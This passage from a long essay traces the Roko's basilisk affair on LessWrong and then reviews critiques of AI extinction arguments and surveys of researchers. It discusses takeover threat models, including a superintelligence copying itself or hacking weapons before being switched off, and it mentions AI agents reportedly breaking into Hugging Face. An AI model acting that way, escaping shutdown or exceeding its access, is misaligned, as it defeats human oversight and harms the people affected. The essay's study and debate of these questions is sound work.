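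Yudkowsky replied in the comments, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told people, partly in capitals, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give those blackmailers a motive for blackmail. He wrote that he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give a superintelligence a reason to carry out a threat, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try to give it one knew enough to succeed. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the whole discussion, leaving a notice that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers."

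Roko deleted his other posts and left. A few months later he came back briefly to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

The ban lasted until October 2015. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time he saw a post censored, hoping to encourage harmful regulation that would make the end of the world slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in. Moderators periodically removed comments about the basilisk, many of which argued against it, so people frightened by the idea had trouble finding the counterarguments.

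### RationalWiki, Slate and Reddit

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the forum had to censor an idea because it was so horrible, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." According to the Alignment Forum's entry, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. People had been calling Roko's text "the Forbidden Post" before a LessWrong user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. Google searches for the new name increased in late 2012.

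RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article. Its editors said they did so because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea they could not discuss on LessWrong. In 2014, one editor said no more such emails had come since the article appeared.

In June 2014 a user of the community site MetaFilter posted a link under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). The user quoted RationalWiki on the "serious psychological distress" of some LessWrong readers, then joked that anyone hearing of the basilisk for the first time might now be in danger of eternal torture.

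A month later, on 17 July, David Auerbach's article in Slate brought the story to a much larger audience. The headline was "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the subtitle was about why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Auerbach was more careful in the article itself, writing that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed that such an AI existed or would exist. But Auerbach also wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", without saying how many, and he repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

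Yudkowsky gave his side on Reddit that August. "I very foolishly yelled at him, called him an idiot," he wrote of Roko. He said he had been shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he never believed Roko's version but feared that some variant might work, and he could see no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

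Yudkowsky was recalling events from four years earlier, and he had a reputation to protect. His 2010 reply partly supports his account, because in it he wrote that people should ignore blackmail of this kind and doubted that anyone had the knowledge to make the threat real. But he also took the general danger seriously enough to censor a post over it. Outsiders who read the capital letters could reasonably conclude that LessWrong's founder was alarmed, but they were wrong to assume that everyone else on the forum felt the same.

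In November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in the hidden text of a cartoon about an AI in a box. Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long complaint about RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned, and moderators temporarily removed his comment. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, several members blamed him for the affair. One argued that he could hardly complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had stopped them from learning about it on LessWrong. Another proposed that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had recently banned people from LessWrong's Facebook group for making stupid comments, including what he called the "hur hur basilisk mockery" crowd.

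### How the argument changed

When LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, it published its own page on the basilisk, and Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote a post correcting the press. His main complaint was that journalists had reversed Roko's argument. Roko had argued that nobody should build a certain kind of AI because it would torture people, but the press reported that he saw this threat as a reason for everybody to help build it. When a commenter in the original discussion objected that such threats were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

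Bensinger quoted two examples. The website Outer Places said Roko was "claiming that we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". Business Insider gave the moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place", since otherwise they would kill you. That version keeps little of Roko's paragraph. It extends the threat from donors who held something back to everyone, turns the benevolent superintelligence into "the robots", and replaces torture with killing.

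Bensinger suspected that the reversal began with RationalWiki, whose editors had described the basilisk as an argument "used" to persuade people to donate, without giving an example of anyone using it that way. Other sites then repeated the claim. His guess is plausible, but a hurried reporter could have made the same mistake independently.

His correction also leaves out part of the post. Roko did want a different design for the AI, but the "trick" in his title was the lottery ticket, a cheap way for donors to satisfy the AI in the meantime. Journalists who thought he was writing about how to appease a future AI misread his conclusion, though the post did discuss appeasement.

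By 2018 the reversed version of Roko's basilisk had reached celebrity news. Elon Musk had thought of a pun on "rococo" and "Roko", looked it up, and found that the musician Grimes had used it three years earlier for a character in a music video. He contacted her, they began a relationship, and reporters had to explain the joke. In The Conversation's version, the AI "might punish us for eternity" if we do not help it into existence, and it tortures people who "opposed or resisted its creation", whereas Roko's AI punished its own supporters. The same year, a programmer in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* gave the basilisk as his reason for working on a new AI, the opposite of what Roko had recommended.

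Reports of the harm to readers grew too. Roko wrote that one person at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky, in his deletion notice, wrote of psychological damage to "at least some readers". The New York Observer then repeated a rumour that a reader had had a nervous breakdown, and a Wikipedia entry at one time claimed Yudkowsky had said that some readers had. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources for that sentence, found that none of them supported it, and called it a game of telephone that started from Roko's remark. But Yudkowsky's notice had already referred to several people rather than one, though he may have known of other cases.

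### Who was afraid of it

LessWrong's 2016 community survey included a section on the basilisk. By then many members had moved to other blogs and forums, and the organiser tried to reach them there too. The survey had 3,083 participants, and roughly half of them answered the questions below. The percentages come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, with the answers about time spent worrying combined into fewer groups.

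| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk? | Yes 8.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 11.8%; no 79.4% | 1,606 |
| What is the longest span of time you've spent worrying about the Basilisk? | None 47.0%; up to an hour 46.8%; a day to a week 5.3%; a month or more 0.9% | 1,518 |
| Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk? | Yes 1.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 3.7%; no 94.5% | 1,611 |
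| Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct? | Yes 5.1%; yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons 23.1%; no 71.8% | 1,469 |

Judging by these answers, the community was not terrified. About one person in five had ever felt any anxiety, even for a moment. The organiser wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for an hour or less, but that figure wrongly includes the 714 people who had not worried at all. Without them it is about 88%. The other 93 people had worried for a day or more, including four who said "years".

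Even the 5.1% who called the argument correct may overstate how many people believed it. A few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey, and eight of these 75 had also said they did not know what the basilisk was.

The survey relied on volunteers, who answered almost six years after the post, by which time the people it had upset most might have left. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit to worrying, while a page of questions about worry could have made others worry. The survey is therefore decent evidence about the community in 2016 but poor evidence about the forum in the week of the deletion.

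It also answers Auerbach's friend. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to report anxiety about the basilisk, but the link was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

RationalWiki insinuated that the basilisk was connected to fundraising, and some critics suspected that MIRI profited from it. Survey respondents who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. But their gifts came to $6,601, about 5% of the total, which roughly matched their 5% share of respondents. People who had merely worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate. The survey's organiser explained the pattern by saying that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worries about AI in general, which seems more likely than the basilisk's threat having made them donate.

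In the 2016 survey, just over half of the members who responded said that thought experiments like this one were not dangerous. The most common reason for considering them dangerous, chosen by 16.7%, was that such thought experiments make everybody involved look foolish. Only 4.2% thought the danger lay purely in the decision theory.

Still, a few people were badly frightened. Besides the person with nightmares and the readers who wrote to RationalWiki, there were LessWrong users who, according to the wiki's editors, tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. Roko's regret also sounds sincere. These accounts don't show how common the distress was, because most are second-hand and people who felt fine had no reason to email anybody. They are consistent with the survey, since a handful of people in a community of thousands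 could have produced all of them.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the affair in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) through the idea of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form although the people who hold them don't call them religious. The paper's sources include the original post, Yudkowsky's comments, the Slate article, and Reddit threads where people proposed ways to defeat the basilisk. LessWrong had deleted the post, so Singler cited a copy and a screenshot on RationalWiki.

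Singler argued that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments. The closest is Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because eternal punishment, however unlikely, outweighs any finite loss. On this account, people who looked down on religion had returned to its stories, casting the coming superintelligence as a being with a will of its own. The resemblance is hard to deny, but a close reading of texts can't establish how many members took the argument seriously, and people who post about the basilisk in a Reddit forum are unlikely to be typical. Roko drew the same comparison in 2020 as an objection to his own argument, arguing that Pascal overlooked the possibility of other gods with other rules, and that some other AI might just as well punish people for helping.

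### The Zizians

In 2025 the basilisk appeared in crime reporting. Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had spent time in the rationalist community, the social movement that grew up around LessWrong, had attracted a small group of followers whom outsiders call the Zizians. Beam (2025) wrote in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that LaSota and her followers were in jail and six people were dead. The headline described LaSota as a killer, but no court had convicted her of killing anyone when it appeared.

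Beam quoted LaSota's blog, where she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. Her first-hand account of taking such a threat seriously is better evidence than any rumour about readers. But her fear was almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punished people for doing too little to save the world. Both involve the idea that a future AI can threaten people today.

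Nobody has shown that the basilisk caused the violence. In *The Zizians*, a critical account, Mojave lists it as one of four parts of the group's philosophy, along with a decision theory and ideas about the two hemispheres of the brain. Mojave also describes tactics such as cutting people off from those who might support them. It would be hard to separate the effect of one forum post from these other influences, and many people have read about the basilisk without hurting anybody.

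Anna Salamon, who directed the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the community, had a different worry. She told Beam that the all-or-nothing picture, in which AI either brings utopia or kills everybody, was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Many AI safety researchers accept the extinction claim, and Salamon was criticising how people hold it. Her criticism would apply even if Roko had never posted anything.

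The basilisk appealed to journalists partly because it was a good image. Longreads' *the delirious violent impossible true story of the zizians* (2025), which recommends Evan Ratliff's article in Wired, begins with a list of strange terms a reporter has to explain, with "Roko's basilisk" second. Ratliff wrote that the Zizians' story had come to seem like "some kind of basilisk", because anyone who examined it was trapped in its world.

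### The ban or the argument

The ban may have made the basilisk famous. The closest thing to a test is to compare it with two posts that Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had published on the site a few months earlier. In one, an AI locked in a box threatens to torture simulated copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out. The other introduced "acausal blackmail", the type of threat on which Roko's argument depends. Neither post was banned, and neither became a news story. The RationalWiki passage that started the coverage of the basilisk was also about the censorship, and the editor who wrote it seems not to have known what the argument was.

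But the comparison is imperfect, because Armstrong's AI threatens its guard, whereas the basilisk supposedly threatens whoever is reading about it. People can therefore pass it on as a dare or a joke, as the MetaFilter post did. The story also outlasted the ban, since Musk and Grimes made the news two and a half years after LessWrong had lifted it. And the ban was itself a reaction to the argument, because Yudkowsky would not have deleted an ordinary post about charitable giving.

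The case also doesn't prove that deleting posts usually backfires, because outsiders never hear about deletions that work. In 2015 a LessWrong commenter made this point by citing a technology forum on Reddit, where a program had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post in public, after shouting at him, and then for years stopped people who disagreed with the argument from saying so on the site. A quiet deletion, or a short refutation left in place, might have ended the matter in a week. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, one unusual incident may not support any strong conclusion. The ban probably turned an obscure post into a story about a community, and the argument probably made that story fun to repeat, but we can't say how much each contributed.

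One lasting effect of the ban was to let critics write the standard account. Five years after LessWrong put up its own page, the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) still recommended RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject". The post described the basilisk as having become "basically a meme used to mock LW", though it was unclear how seriously anyone on the forum had taken it.

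Critics have since used the meme against the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* attacks the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. It calls the basilisk a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds" and that came from the website of one of the book's authors. As evidence, it quotes a sentence about the ban that also appears in the Alignment Forum's entry. The paragraph before that sentence in the entry begins by stating that LessWrong's users broadly rejected the argument.

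## Published criticism and the replies to it

Critics of AI safety research often quote its strangest stories, and their essays are the clearest record of the field losing credibility with some people, though a poor guide to how many. People who find an argument silly usually stop reading, so those who write rebuttals are unusual, and many of them would reject the extinction claim however it was worded. Their essays can at least show what they object to. A rough way to check how much an objection depends on the exotic story is to remove the story and see how much of the objection remains.

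### A clever machine with a stupid goal

Steven Pinker has made the best-known complaint that the paperclip story is incoherent. A system that pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", he wrote in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), set out the objection at more length. He discussed the paper clip scenario alongside an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that makes people happy by attaching them to dopamine drips. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so dim that it misunderstands a simple request.

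Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about human foolishness in a public argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019. He thought one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He added that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to preserve itself once the coffee had arrived. (The arithmetic of the million paperclips is a partial answer, since a robot that is not quite sure it delivered the coffee still has something to do.)

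Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejected the idea that a superintelligent system would pursue a stupid goal, though she did not mention paperclips. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes an interview in which she said she did not believe that such a system "wouldn't care about our values".

Defenders reply with the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the AI may know that people want to go on living and still have no reason to care. Pinker himself separates goals from intelligence, yet he also claimed that intelligence is the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends. But a machine can only balance the goals it has, so one whose only goal is to make paperclips has nothing to balance. Working out what people intend is a skill that doesn't require good motives, since con artists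 have it too.

This reply works less well against Mitchell, who may accept that someone could build an uncaring superintelligence but doubt that anyone would end up with one.

It also leaves Pinker's point about testing untouched. His advice on an all-powerful doomsday computer was "Don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues turn this thought, which other critics share, into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

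1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are worth little, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and all agree to stop. No leading lab joined the pause requested in the March 2023 open letter.

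Their answer about the later checkpoints would not persuade Pinker, because it assumes a machine that can do almost anything it plans, and he thinks no such machine will exist. He sees intelligence as a collection of particular skills that depend on knowledge, which a system can gather only as fast as events in the world allow. Without human help, he wrote, an AI that sought power would be an "impotent brain in a vat". He also pointed out that rates of death in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, because societies learned to make technology safer.

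Most of the case in Pinker's essay would stand without the paperclip joke, but some of it has dated. He wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", which was fair in 2019 but is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

A better explanation might not have persuaded Pinker. Häggström (2019), a mathematician who had debated him at an event, recalled explaining the difference between an AI's final goals and its instrumental ones. Minutes later, Pinker raised an objection that the explanation had been meant to answer. This account relies on Häggström's memory, but it is consistent with what Pinker has written. In *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) called the threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. He had also listed Russell among the sceptics,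 although Russell worries about badly designed systems of this sort.

Some critics argue that AI could soon do serious harm by following bad instructions, even without being superintelligent, and that the remedy is to deal with human failings such as recklessness and greed. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. Its main premises are that AI threatens human existence only in combination with such failings, and that we have good reason to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the worst cases to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every accident counts as a human failing, the first premise becomes true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

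### Capitalism, religion and TESCREAL

Other critics have focused more on why people believe the story than on whether it is coherent. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI. He wrote that the scenario "sounds absurd to most people" and asked why so many technologists took it seriously. He answered that they worked in companies that behaved the same way, growing as fast as possible and destroying their competitors. He argued that when Silicon Valley tried to imagine superintelligence, it came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

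Chiang thought the AI in these stories lacked insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Most adults have this ability, but he argued that corporations don't, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for using it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations resemble the imagined AI but denied that this was a reason to doubt the danger. He argued that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole without concluding that astronomers are wrong about black holes. He also pointed out that the idea that AI is dangerous did not come from Silicon Valley, whose billionaires took it up later.

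Chiang's comparison even helps the defenders answer Pinker, because a corporation is a familiar example of something that understands human values quite well but acts on few of them. Facebook, as Alexander put it, "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, because it consists of people who know that, but it has no incentive to do anything about it.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. Others complained that Alexander gave no reasons for believing in the danger. Chiang's one direct argument was that superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems all day. A blog reader replied that a powerful enough mathematician would want our atoms too, to prove better theorems.

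Of all the critics here, Chiang relied most heavily on the exotic story. His satire depended on the resemblance between a startup and an AI that runs a strawberry farm, and it would hardly have worked on Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles. But he also had other reasons for disbelief, and he later wrote a New Yorker article against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that the idea becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Perrigo's Time profile, *Ted Chiang*, quoted him as finding it "just jarring" to hear people discuss such a machine as something that will actually exist.

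The comparison with religion is also about where the belief comes from. In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who thought claims about AI and extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research". An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares AI narratives with biblical texts in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. Because the paperclip maximizer scenario doesn't end in paradise, this comparison fits it less well than it fits the futurists the essay cites, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

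Singler found that the basilisk invites the same comparison. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduces a more unusual complaint from Carl Brown, who runs the programming channel Internet of Bugs. He thought that even people who are warned not to take the story seriously are left with the image of an impossibly powerful AI, which "sticks in people's heads". He gave no evidence for this, but if he is right, the basilisk makes people more afraid of AI, whereas critics and defenders usually worry that it makes them laugh.

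Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most ambitious attempt to explain the field by its origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements aim to surpass present-day humanity through technology. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

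Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that its supporters use the language of safety to "evade accountability". They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. They criticize both people who want to build AI quickly and those who fear it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres had traced both camps to common origins.

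The label appeals partly because it makes sense of something outsiders find baffling. Ethan Zuckerman adopted it in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, calling it essential to understanding a debate that "otherwise seems esoteric, if not entirely insane". This is fairly good evidence that the field's ideas looked mad to an informed commentator, though he was describing the whole debate and not a particular story.

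Defenders have objected to both the history and the grouping. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging an idea by where it came from. It argues that by this method, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan found the concept useful for showing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but thought Torres had confused shared premises with shared beliefs. Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech, but it would be odd to treat them as one party. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths.

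Brennan also wrote that Torres calls the movement dangerous mainly because of its fondness for "wild thought experiments". In one of these lesser-known cases, Yudkowsky argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replied that moral philosophers discuss equally repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres had found little evidence of anyone acting on the movement's thought experiments. But Brennan conceded that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger."

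Torres's history shows that people can judge a thought experiment, the extinction claim and the community separately. Torres was once a longtermist, and wrote both *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, which accuses Pinker of attacking straw men, and the Salon article that Pinker was answering in 2019. After turning against the movement, Torres still supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and still expected advanced technology to cause a global catastrophe if it kept developing at the same rate. Torres lost faith in the people in the movement but went on fearing much the same outcome, so the paperclip thought experiment can hardly explain the change of mind.

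The origin of a claim cannot make it false. If a eugenicist had been the first to suggest that an AI would seek resources, that would not change how likely AIs are to seek them. But most people cannot check the arguments themselves and have to decide whom to trust, so they can reasonably consider who is making a claim and what they stand to gain from it.

### Distraction and advertising

Ryan Calo, a law professor, accepted that most people who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction were sincere. But in a 2023 essay for Undark, he asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested two reasons. The first was that companies would have to spend a lot to reduce bias, job losses and environmental damage, while the risk of extinction might require little more of them than white papers and workshops. The second was that "doomsaying is great marketing", since a technology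 that could end humanity must be very powerful.

*Nature* made a similar case in an editorial that June, urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Swoboda and colleagues combine several such texts into a Distraction Argument, which they do not attribute in full to any one critic. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that if such talk has those effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

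| Alleged effect of talk about existential risk | Objection |
|---|---|
| It increases hype about AI and investment in it. | The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom, and some of the money could go towards reducing present harms. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation. | Academics, politicians and others signed the 2023 statement too. Executives already had power, and industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down. |
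| AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. | There is little evidence that they do so consistently. It would be a risky strategy, because frightened people may demand regulation now. |
| Political leaders concentrate on laws for future AI. | Recent measures have dealt with present problems such as deepfakes and bias. |

Swoboda and colleagues object to the other premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that worry about one danger can draw attention to others. They allow that some distraction may occur. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort.

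These objections show that the critics have not proved that distraction occurs, but they do not rule it out. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Most of the points in the table also do not refute Calo's version of the argument. He argued that money and attention are finite, whatever executives do with them, and that the signatories had themselves asked for extinction risk to be a "priority". Experiments and records of funding and legislation could test whether people who hear about extinction really care less about present harms.

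The advertising argument is partly about motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. It also fits some people much better than others. In 2017 Chiang considered whether Silicon Valley was using superintelligence as a distraction and decided it was not, because Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI even though he had plenty to distract people from. By 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, which made the suspicion more reasonable. The argument is hard to apply to Coxon, who had nothing obvious to advertise when he resigned from Anthropic.

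Calo thought that some signatories imagined an AI that becomes conscious and kills people on purpose, and that others imagined a run of disastrous accidents after people had given AI control of infrastructure and markets. He called these scenarios "Skynet or Lemony Snicket." Bostrom described a different danger, which requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Calo did not mention Bostrom's paperclip story. An accurate telling of it might have given him a better account of what he was rejecting, though he would still have objected to the downsides of worrying about it.

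### Toy cases and a low bar

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, criticised the thought experiments from inside the field. *Superintelligence* had first drawn him to the subject. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He wanted the field to keep growing, but he had always been uncomfortable with its "intentionally silly thought experiments", and he did not think the published arguments were good enough to justify the millions of dollars and the many career changes they had inspired.

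Garfinkel told Lempel that many machine learning researchers "bounce off" the classic arguments. As he understood it, they notice that even the people who tell the paperclip story call it unrealistic, and they grow suspicious when nobody offers a realistic version. People who worry about pandemics or climate change, by contrast, can describe concretely what might happen. The arguments also put researchers off because they include little about how AI development works. By his recollection, *Superintelligence* has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, a central method for training advanced systems.

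This is the closest any of these critics comes to saying that the exotic story itself caused the doubt. But it is one person's impression of his colleagues, and he attributes the harm mainly to the lack of a serious example alongside the silly one about paperclips.

Garfinkel thought it reasonable for busy people to be suspicious and move on, but he pointed out that being suspicious of an argument doesn't identify a mistake in it. He judged critics more harshly if they wrote opinion pieces without studying what they were attacking. He sided with the defenders of the orthogonality thesis.

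He then tried to find the mistakes himself. In the classic arguments, he said, AI tends to change the world rather little until a machine with roughly human abilities suddenly appears. He put the chance of such a large jump below 10%. If progress is more gradual, people should see smaller failures before catastrophic ones, and the break-in at Hugging Face looks like one of the smaller failures.

His next objection was that developers do not first make a system intelligent and then choose its goal. In a simple thermostat, the metal strip that makes the device act as if it wants a steady temperature also enables it to keep one. In reinforcement learning, too, a system's apparent goals and its abilities develop together. So he doubted that people would ever build enormously capable machines while still having no idea how to give them sensible goals.

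He also distrusted arguments that treat an AI's goal as a random draw. If an aeroplane had ten windows that could each be open or shut, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations would leave at least one open. Planes still fly with their windows shut, because engineers do not choose combinations at random.

Garfinkel had received little detailed pushback. Some people told him he was giving arguments too little weight only because nobody had written them up at length. In conversation, defenders of a sudden jump in AI capabilities mentioned the rapid rise of human intelligence, or the possibility that one insight or enough computing power would cause the jump. A defender can answer the aeroplane example by pointing to inner alignment: engineers can see whether a window is open, but they cannot yet reliably see what goal a trained network has, and several different goals might produce the same good behaviour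 in tests. Careful engineers could therefore choose badly without knowing it, although this does not justify treating their choice as a random draw.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) addresses people who treat their suspicion as a reason to dismiss the risk. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was mainly answering the *Nature* editorial, which had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Courts already accept unequal burdens of proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Similarly, Price argued, those who want to set aside the risk of extinction have to make a much stronger case than those who want to examine it.

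To show how sure a critic should be before dismissing a catastrophic risk, Price compared the space shuttle *Challenger* with commercial aviation. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, though its engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Even at that rate, a risk to eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. By this standard, a critic who is 99% sure that the paperclip story is nonsense is not nearly sure enough to dismiss it.

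The principle gives a reason to investigate a risk, but it cannot show that the risk is real or how much money should be spent on it. Taken alone, it would also justify investigating any scenario with a horrible enough outcome. Brennan answered a similar worry by saying that people who fear AI generally expect dangerous systems soon, and are not reorganising their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Price relied on expertise as well as the size of the threat, noting that leading AI scientists such as Russell were among those giving the warning. Without the requirement for expert support, there would be a strong case for spending public money on Roko's basilisk, since it threatens something arguably worse than extinction.

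## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Garfinkel's remark that machine learning researchers "bounce off" the classic arguments was only his impression of his colleagues. Surveys and interviews give a better idea of how many researchers know the arguments and what they think of them. They are less useful for explaining why researchers have doubts, partly because none of the questions described here mentions the paperclip maximizer.

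### What researchers have heard of

The most direct attempt to study this is the survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

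Asked about their familiarity with instrumental convergence, the step in the paperclip argument that explains why the machine would harm anyone, 63% of researchers chose one of the two lowest answers, as did 70% of academics. The share was lower for the alignment problem, at 33%, and highest for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for the goal of the AI in Roko's argument, at 77%. But 43% also knew little or nothing of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so a researcher can be competent without knowing a particular term.

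Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, so quoting it makes researchers look less informed than they were. It gives the figure as 21%, but that is the share who knew the concept a fair amount or well. About 16% more must have known it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share may be higher, because the other 63% includes any experts who had heard the term but knew nothing more about it.

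People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with this while knowing almost nothing about instrumental convergence. The statement they agreed with is close to instrumental convergence but not identical, since Bostrom derives self-preservation from having almost any goal.

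### Tools and agents

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field called "AI as controllable tool", respondents expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. They tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could just turn off an AI that behaved badly. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", respondents expected AIs to develop drives of their own and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

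The clusters are patterns in the answers, and many people held some beliefs from each. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about one in five must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a person can think a small risk of catastrophe deserves serious work and also that newspapers exaggerate it.

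The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with five of Field's nine statements, then the average answer in each group on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
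|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
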